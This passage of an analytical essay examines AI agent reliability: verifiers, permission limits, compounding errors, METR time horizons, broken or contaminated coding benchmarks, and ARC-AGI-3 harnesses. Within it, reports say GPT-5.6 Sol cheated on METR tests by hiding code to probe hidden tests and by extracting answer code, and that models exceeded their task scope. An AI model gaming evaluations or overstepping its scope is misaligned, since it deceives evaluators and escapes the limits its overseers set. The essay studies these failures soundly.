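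The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that higher capability has made agents succeed repeatedly on more tasks, but has done little to reduce variation between runs or to help agents identify their own failures on open-ended work.

### Engineering around an unreliable model

Even with current models, engineers can build the surrounding system so that fewer failures reach anyone and those that do cause less harm.

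#### Outside verifiers

An outside verifier, such as the one in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo, helps the erratic agent most. With a perfect verifier and up to two retries, that agent passes a given task 99.2% of the time. Retries don't help the steady agent, which fails the same fifth of tasks every time, but the verifier still stops those failures from reaching a customer.

Retrying requires a verifier, which someone has to write, and each extra attempt uses more compute. The verifier's mistakes also matter more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose it has a 10% chance of accepting each bad result, independently each time. If the agent cannot do a task and tries up to ten times, the chance that the verifier accepts a bad result is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

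Using a second language model as a verifier costs less than building a dedicated program, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that such a monitor has the same reliability problems as the agent it supervises, whereas fixed rules miss any failure their writers did not foresee. Having several agents vote has a similar weakness, because real models often share training data and make the same mistakes. If three agents were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, their majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time, at three times the cost of one agent. With shared mistakes, the gain is likely to be smaller.

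#### Limited permissions

Permission limits work even if nobody can tell whether an action is right. A travel-booking agent whose payment card has a £200 limit cannot spend £2,000, however badly it misreads the request.

Such limits are especially useful against rare disasters, which testing can hardly rule out. To be 95% confident that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a disaster. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If an agent has no means of deleting the database, the company doesn't need to estimate how often it would try.

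An agent with restricted access can't do jobs that need the access it lacks, and it can still misuse the access it has. The most common violation on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund, and an agent that handles refunds has to be able to issue them.

#### Human approval

A person can check each refund before it goes out, but at two minutes each, a thousand refunds take more than 33 hours, which may be most of what the company hoped to save. People may also approve refunds too readily. Rabanser and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, as one possible reason users misjudge how reliable agents are.

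A company could save money by sending a person only the refunds the agent is unsure about, but this requires good discrimination. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence separated successes from failures no better than chance, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. For now, a company would do better to choose which refunds to review by how much is at stake, for example by requiring a supervisor to approve every refund above $500.

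Needing approval also changes what the product is, because the agent then assists a person instead of replacing one.

#### Fixed workflows

In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the order of the steps. For a refund, the code could check the customer's identity, look up the fare, calculate the amount and make the payment. The language model would only interpret the customer's message and write the reply. This removes the variation in step order that Rabanser and colleagues observed, and the code does the arithmetic instead of the model.

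In Oota and colleagues' experiments, enforcing a plan in code helped a lot on household tasks but much less on software repair. This approach also requires an engineer to write and maintain a workflow for each kind of request. A customer's request to cancel one leg of a trip, move another and use a voucher may not fit any of these workflows.

#### Reversible actions

Engineers can also make mistakes easier to undo, for example by having the agent save an email as a draft or reserve a seat before paying for it. The system then has to keep old copies and wait before making changes final, so tasks take longer. The system also cannot recall an email once the agent has sent it, and an old copy helps only if somebody notices the error in time.

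Restoring the data is also not enough. If an engineer restores a database but the agent's context still contains a message that the update succeeded, the agent will continue from a false premise. Rabanser and colleagues list as an open research question whether a checkpoint should save the whole context, a summary of it or an explicit plan, and how an agent can resume from one without contradictions.

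### Why coding agents came first

Most of these remedies take little extra work for coding agents. Programmers already write tests to catch mistakes, so a large software project often has a verifier before anyone uses an agent on it. Version control keeps earlier states of the code, and an agent can work on a separate copy until somebody accepts its changes. A failed test also gives the agent specific information about what to fix, whereas a dissatisfied customer may leave without explaining the problem.

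A program can grade an agent's work on τ-bench because the benchmark's designers stored the correct final database for every task. Such automatic grading is unusual, since an airline handling a real refund request has no stored answer to check the agent against. If the airline could compute that answer automatically, it would have little need for the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues instead say that coding assistants became popular despite their imperfect reliability because a person approves the output before it takes effect. Review and tests probably both mattered, but review is harder to scale. One person could not carefully read all the code that agents wrote for the port of Bun, so Sumner relied heavily on the tests, which missed some errors.

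Tests also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so coding agents may be ahead of other agents partly because their models are better trained and partly because their work is checked better at run time. The success of the products alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Reliability as a control problem

Stefano Soatto of Amazon Web Services (AWS) regards agent reliability as a problem for control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats. Control engineers measure what a system does, compare it with the target and correct the difference. Enough feedback can make a system of unreliable parts fairly reliable.

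This view emphasizes whether the loop around a model can detect and correct errors, more than whether the model itself plans. In control theory terms, detecting errors requires the system to be observable, meaning that its outputs reveal its state. Correcting them requires it to be controllable, meaning that the available actions can bring it to the desired state. A payment system is not observable if its page freezes without showing whether the bank has taken the money. A database is not controllable if it is deleted and has no backup. A better model would not fix either problem, but access to the bank's records would fix the first and having a backup would fix the second.

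Much of the mathematics is harder to apply to agents. The cart has a position, a speed and a measurable distance from its goal. The state of a coding agent's task includes the text in its context, the files on disk and what the user wanted but did not say, and nobody has equations for how these change. LeCun's learned world model is an attempt to replace such equations. Agent tasks also rarely have a number that shrinks steadily as the work gets better. The count of failing tests comes close, which is another advantage of coding.

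### Solving the problem or narrowing the task

Critics can object that an agent with a spending limit, a fixed workflow and a supervisor is reliable only because it no longer does the work people wanted an agent to do. This is partly true, since every limit in the refund system excludes some request that a good human clerk could handle.

Engineers in other fields narrow the task too. They usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, what requests an agent will face, or what conditions it must work under. An engineer who builds a refund workflow has to settle these questions for refunds. Narrowing the task therefore helps define "reliable", as well as making the agent fail less often.

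Some of the narrowing is also temporary. A company can begin by requiring approval for every refund, then drop the requirement for small amounts once it finds few errors in the records. Rabanser and colleagues similarly recommend minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use. They warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that a company might deploy an agent too early because of a good score.

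The remedies differ most in how well they transfer to a new job. A company that adds hotel bookings to its refund agent can keep the spending limits and the approval screen, but it needs a new workflow and new checks. As long as people have to write these for every job, engineers can build reliable products this way, but not a reliable general agent. Language models could remove part of this limitation by writing the checks, as one did for Kambhampati's travel planner, but their programs are not always correct. A faulty check can be worse than none because people stop looking at work that has passed it.

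## Whether errors accumulate over long tasks

Checks matter most on long jobs, where every step gives an agent another chance to make a mistake that nobody catches. LeCun has turned this worry into an argument that language models can't be trusted with anything long. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave at Harvard in March 2024, he supposed that each token a model produces has a probability *e* of taking its answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

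*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The formula also applies to agents if *n* is the number of steps instead of tokens. An agent with a 1% chance of error per step completes 37% of its 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰) and almost none of its 1,000-step tasks.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. It also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake.

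Suppose the agent notices and repairs 90% of its errors. Then only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and it completes 90% of its 100-step tasks (0.999¹⁰⁰). At 1,000 steps, its success rate is back to 37%. Repair lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long, but success still decays exponentially with task length. To complete 90% of 1,000-step tasks, it would have to repair 99% of its errors.

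Current agents do repair errors, as they did in most of the successful terminal runs in *Failure as a Process* and in the port of Bun. Reasoning models also write tens of thousands of tokens and still arrive at valid plans. For a model to have an even chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a lasting error, its rate of lasting errors must be below 0.007% per token. So either lasting errors are extremely rare or most tokens don't matter much to the answer.

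The formula also applies to people and to planners with a world model as much as to language models, so it supports LeCun's diagnosis only if language models can't notice their own errors. Otherwise it mostly supports people who want outside checks, such as Kambhampati and the reliability engineers, because a good verifier helps an agent repair a larger share of its errors.

### Drifting away from the training data

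Errors may also cause further errors, which would make the problem worse than the formula implies. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University proved a result about this effect in imitation learning.

Suppose the model errs with probability ε per step as long as it stays in situations that the demonstrations covered. After its first mistake, it is somewhere the demonstrators never went, and in the worst case it does everything wrong from then on. A first mistake at step *t* of a *T*-step task then leads to *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes in all. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

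ε · (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε · *T*(*T* + 1)/2

The bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. If ε is 0.1%, the bound is about 5 mistakes over 100 steps and 20 over 200. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a single error, so real agents won't necessarily do this badly. But the taxi model trained only on shortest routes came close, producing very few valid routes when it was frequently forced to take detours.

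The usual remedy is to let the model make its own mistakes during training. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a method called DAgger, in which the model acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the model reaches, and the model trains on those corrections as well. If the model loses at most *u* steps to each mistake before it is back on course, its expected loss is roughly *u*ε*T* steps, which now grows in proportion to the task's length. With *u* equal to 5, the expected loss is 0.5 steps over a 100-step task and 1 step over a 200-step task.

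Reinforcement learning works in a similar way without the expert, because the model learns from runs that include its own errors. This is a good argument for the large-scale training view, but it applies only to mistakes that the training environments allow. In the same Harvard lecture, LeCun recommended abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control. That also counters drift, since the planner searches again from the agent's actual state, but it depends on a world model that is accurate even in states outside the original plan.

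### How METR measures a time horizon

None of this establishes how quickly real agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. The most widely used evidence is METR's time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timings. The agent then attempts each task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

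*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *p*(*t*) is 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent works unsupervised for two hours. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

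The horizon has risen fast. METR's original paper put it at 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. A forecaster's post from March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Whatever its exact value, *e* has been falling quickly in models of the kind LeCun called doomed. This is the best evidence here for the large-scale training view, at least for tasks that a program can score.

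### Why the latest figures are shaky

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and considers any measurement above that length unreliable. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change such a figure considerably.

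Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the runs with cheating.

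| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure could understate its ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

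The reliability engineers see the spread between 11 and 270 hours as evidence that an average success rate isn't enough. An agent that gets a passing score in an unintended way hasn't accumulated errors in LeCun's sense.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially on the new plot.

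Even well inside the measurable range, the horizons are less certain than they appear. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimates shifted even though the models had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The human timings are another source of error. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the timings were systematically off by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR happened to give its harder tasks to stronger people.

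Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans may also not be equal increases in difficulty for an agent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data from 26 models to estimate how difficulty changes with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

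### Does an agent have a half-life?

The shape of METR's curve might show how errors build up. The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Success then halves with every additional *h* minutes:

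*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. If *h* is one day, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a day's work and a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under this model, every agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought close enough given the noise.

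Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. On its original suite, METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. If the 50% horizon were a half-life, the model should pass 94% of 27-minute tasks, not 80%. This one result could be chance, since the 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. But METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, published before it corrected a fitting error, were 1 hour 3 minutes and 14 hours 30 minutes, a ratio of 0.07.

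The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length vary considerably in how hard they are for an agent. If Opus 4.5 never failed half of the tasks and had a half-life of 37 minutes on the rest, it would pass all of the first half and 60% of the second on 27-minute tasks, or 80% overall. On tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it would still pass all of the first half but almost none of the second, or about 50% overall. These totals match the measured figures, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. The split is artificial, since no agent is perfect on half of all tasks regardless of length, but it shows how a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the gap.

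METR's repeated runs support the same conclusion. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only 3% of tasks. So a 50% success rate at this length mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and much less an accumulation of random errors. Supporters of large-scale training can say that GPT-5 has yet to practise the skills needed for the tasks it never solves. Reliability engineers can reply that customers can't tell in advance which third a new task belongs to.

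The success rates of OpenAI's agents on its own research work also fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would imply. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the agents should have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks. In March, the corresponding figures were 23% and 13%, and the model would have predicted 5% for the longer tasks.

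#### Falling failure rates, or a mixture of tasks?

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

The parameter λ sets the time scale. As the task goes on, the failure rate stays constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and all were below 1. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail the further they get, the opposite of what one would expect if errors accumulated. Opus 4.5 puzzled him because its estimated *k* was similar to other agents', but the gap between its horizons would require a *k* of about 0.48.

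The choice of curve matters a lot to anyone who needs an agent to be right 99% of the time. For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, Ord's constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. A Weibull curve with the same 50% horizon and a *k* of 0.6 gives 37 seconds. According to Ord, METR's own curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull does. We can't tell from the data which curve is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. This uncertainty supports the reliability view most, because businesses need to know the 99% horizon and nobody does.

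People had a *k* of about 0.37. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord's 2025 article gives 6.25% for that prediction, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. People also differ in skill, so the success rate on the longest tasks may reflect what the most skilled people can do.

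The same doubt applies to agents, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. Across a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the failure rate appears to fall over time even if the rate on each task is constant, because most of the early failures are on the hard tasks. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that more data of the same kind can't fix this, because any curve of METR's form is compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task.

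Zhao shows that repeated runs can help test whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, an agent's chance of passing the task in both of two runs is 2^(−*t*/*h*) squared, or 2^(−2*t*/*h*), which is also its chance of passing an equally tractable task of twice the length once. The share of one-hour tasks that the agent passes twice should therefore match the share of two-hour tasks that it passes once, however much tractability varies among the tasks, provided it varies in the same way at both lengths. If the failure rate falls during a task, the share of one-hour tasks passed twice would be smaller than the share of two-hour tasks passed once, and if the rate rises, it would be larger.

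Zhao found no model in METR's data for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, pairs of runs from different batches favoured a rising rate. The evidence from the newer release is less clear. In the same test, three of the five strong models that could be tested showed a rising rate. But when Zhao compared all pairs of runs on only the tasks METR had timed people doing, none of ten did.

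LeCun's argument requires a rising rate if errors compound. But according to Zhao, the rate could also rise without compounding, if long tasks get harder for agents faster than the time humans take suggests. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because each task appears at only one length.

### Experiments that vary only the length

Researchers can avoid this by giving a model the same kind of step repeatedly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models using a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan that the model needed.

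A model that gets each step of such a task right with probability *p* has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without an error. At 99% accuracy that is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. The second model looks barely better than the first on a short test but can do a job ten times as long, which explains the paper's title. Larger models did complete many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on a single turn, which helps the case for more training.

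The models also became less accurate as the task went on, and not only because of its length. Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in a model's history, then measured its accuracy on a later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. This was true of larger models too. The result violates the assumption that errors are independent, but in a way that supports LeCun's conclusion. It also resembles the drift that Ross and Bagnell described, with a history of the model's own mistakes as the unfamiliar situation.

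Models that reasoned at length before each answer largely avoided the effect and could carry out far more steps in one go. According to LeCun's slide, only a major redesign could fix the problem. Further training and more computation per answer seem to have been enough here, though the task, adding up numbers, was very simple.

These results are evidence against the idea that agents fail on long tasks only because they can't plan, since the models failed even when they were given the plan. LeCun could answer that keeping a running total requires tracking a state, which is part of what he wants a world model to do. The results also suggest a simple precaution for engineers, which is to have the harness remove an agent's failed attempts from the context once the agent has corrected them, so that later steps don't build on them.

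Tests of agents that interact over many turns can examine timing more directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows each agent for up to 20 steps and records the first step at which it makes a "claim", which ends the episode. The analysis estimates *h*ᵢ(*t*), the chance that agent *i* claims at step *t* if it has held out until then:

ln( *h*ᵢ(*t*) / (1 − *h*ᵢ(*t*)) ) = α*ₜ* + **X**ᵢ · **β**

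The term α*ₜ* gives every step its own baseline risk, **X**ᵢ describes the agent's experimental condition, and **β** measures the effect of each factor. This design separates the effect of a later step from the effect of a longer task, which METR's curve can mix together. It still has a milder form of the mixture problem, because the agents left at step 15 are the steadier ones, which can make the risk appear to fall.

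The timing of errors in ordinary runs is also relevant. In *Failure as a Process*, the decisive errors mostly came early in the failed runs. If errors were spread evenly through a run, their median position would be near the middle. The measure is biased towards early errors, since nothing that happens after the outcome is settled can be decisive. Still, when an agent was working competently from a false premise, an early check of that premise might have saved the run, while greater accuracy later would not have.

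## Whether agent skills carry over to unfamiliar environments and real work

An agent may stay on track through a long task only when the task resembles those it was trained on. Supporters of large-scale training expect its skills to carry over to new environments, while LeCun expects them to fail there. Demonstrations and benchmark scores often can't settle the question, because outsiders seldom know how unfamiliar the tasks were to the agent.

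### Why a demonstration can mislead

Suppose a company tries its booking agent on 20 trips. The agent succeeds on six, and the company films the most impressive one. The film is genuine, but viewers won't learn about the 14 failures.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. An agent that books a difficult trip only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). Engineers may also have tailored the harness to the trip, for instance by writing one airline's booking steps into the instructions, or the agent's training may have included the same trip and its solution.

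A benchmark fixes the tasks and the number of attempts in advance, so a company can't show only its successes. But the company can still fit the harness to the tasks. A benchmark can also make it more likely that a model was trained on the tasks, because developers who collect text from the public web may collect the benchmark and its answers too.

Tests of good conduct have the same limits. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. That is a large improvement, but a test written after an incident will mostly cover that kind of incident. OpenAI still shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for exceeding its scope.

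### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of coding agents. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a bug report and the code from before programmers fixed the bug, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI, which created this version in 2024, gave it up in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

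OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required a detail the agent could not have known. One required a new function to be called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem's description. Other tests checked for fixes that were not in the description.

Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no honest repair could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%.

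But GPT-5.2 did solve 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its reasoning text that the project had added such a parameter in about that version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers while questioning the models, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

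This is a clear example of approximate retrieval, but it doesn't show how much of a typical score comes from memory. The faulty tests, meanwhile, lower scores by rejecting good work. Subtracting a fixed amount from an agent's score therefore won't give its real ability.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best success rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, others were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass, and some task descriptions left out requirements.

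The best model's 80.3% success rate means it passed 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on the review. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps 105 or more. Lax tests explain some of these passes.

Agents may also have looked up the answers. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding agent, analyzed Claude Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent found the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor sealed off the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark for the same reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

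Cursor's figures are less damning together than separately. Successes with a looked-up fix account for about 55 points of the original score, but sealing off the answers lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three-quarters of those problems without looking anything up, so an agent that copies an answer may still be able to work it out.

### Games without instructions

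A better test would use unpublished tasks unlike anything in the training data. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to this. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026 and describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing on the grid changes until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then work out how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. 25 games are public, but the official scores come from a separate set of 55, which the designers made harder and deliberately different.

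#### What the score measures

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent finishes it in *a*, the agent's score for the level is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

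A score therefore isn't the share of games the agent completed. An agent could total 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by nearly matching the baseline on the first four levels of every five-level game and never finishing the fifth.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the environments, but a typical person doesn't solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

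#### From 0.5% to 99.9%

At launch, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. The official scores then rose quickly.

| Model | Harness | Score on the 55 games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, March 2026) | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

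The last two rows concern the same model. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and must choose which notes to carry between turns. According to OpenAI's July post, the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

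The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and shortens the history through compaction, as Codex does. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the 62.7% score shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the 99.9% score shows how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. The 99.9% score is closer to what a Codex customer gets. The foundation now publishes both.

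TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to news reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. But the headline overstates the harness's role. When OpenAI turned on much the same memory settings for Sol, Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra needed the harness for its near-perfect score, but no harness of this kind had produced a similar score with Sol.

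The better memory also made the test cheaper. Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, while its best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098. The Provider Adapter run still cost about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

#### What Astra did in the games

The notes Astra carried forward are unusually informative about how it played. It recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make, using a shorthand it devised during the game. One note lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order, such as extending one to length 3 and then retracting the other to length 2.

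In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for the rules of combat and a third for the guards' patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

A program that predicts where a guard will be after each move is a world model by LeCun's definition, and searching over its predictions is planning. It is also the kind of explicit, readable model that Marcus asks for, but nobody built it into the agent. This is harder to reconcile with LeCun's view than the results on formal planning problems, because a PDDL file specifies what every action does, while in the games the agent has to find this out.

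With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't win by trying everything. The foundation found that once a leading model has the rules right, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

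#### How unfamiliar the games were

The foundation keeps its scored games private, but it can't inspect what companies train on. It believes developers trained recent models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the colours those benchmarks use, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmarks nor the colours.

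Developers could do the same for ARC-AGI-3 by generating thousands of similar games. Astra appeared more than five months after the public games did, and OpenAI had studied those games closely by July. If OpenAI trained on such games, Astra may have learned specifically how to discover the rules of small grid games. That would be a much more general skill than remembering a bug fix, but Astra's performance on the games would then be weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar websites.

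Even without such training, the games leave out much of what real work involves. Their rules never vary by chance, each has a definite way to win, and the state changes only when the player acts. A booking agent's payment page, by contrast, can change while the agent waits, and it has no undo key. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

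Others have since claimed higher scores, but these are hard to compare with the official ones. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness and compares it with the model's official 30.16%. The run covered 25 games, the same number as the public set. The foundation never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

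### How much the harness contributes

To measure the effect of fitting a harness to particular games, the foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses based on three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of one game the researchers had not seen, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. A demonstration on only one of these games would have made the agent look either generally capable at games or useless.

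Harnesses matter as much in ordinary technical work. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 16 more of the 45 tasks in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own harness. In a December 2025 post that Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard reproduces, Sayash Kapoor announced that CORE-Bench was solved, a week after his group published its first results for the model.

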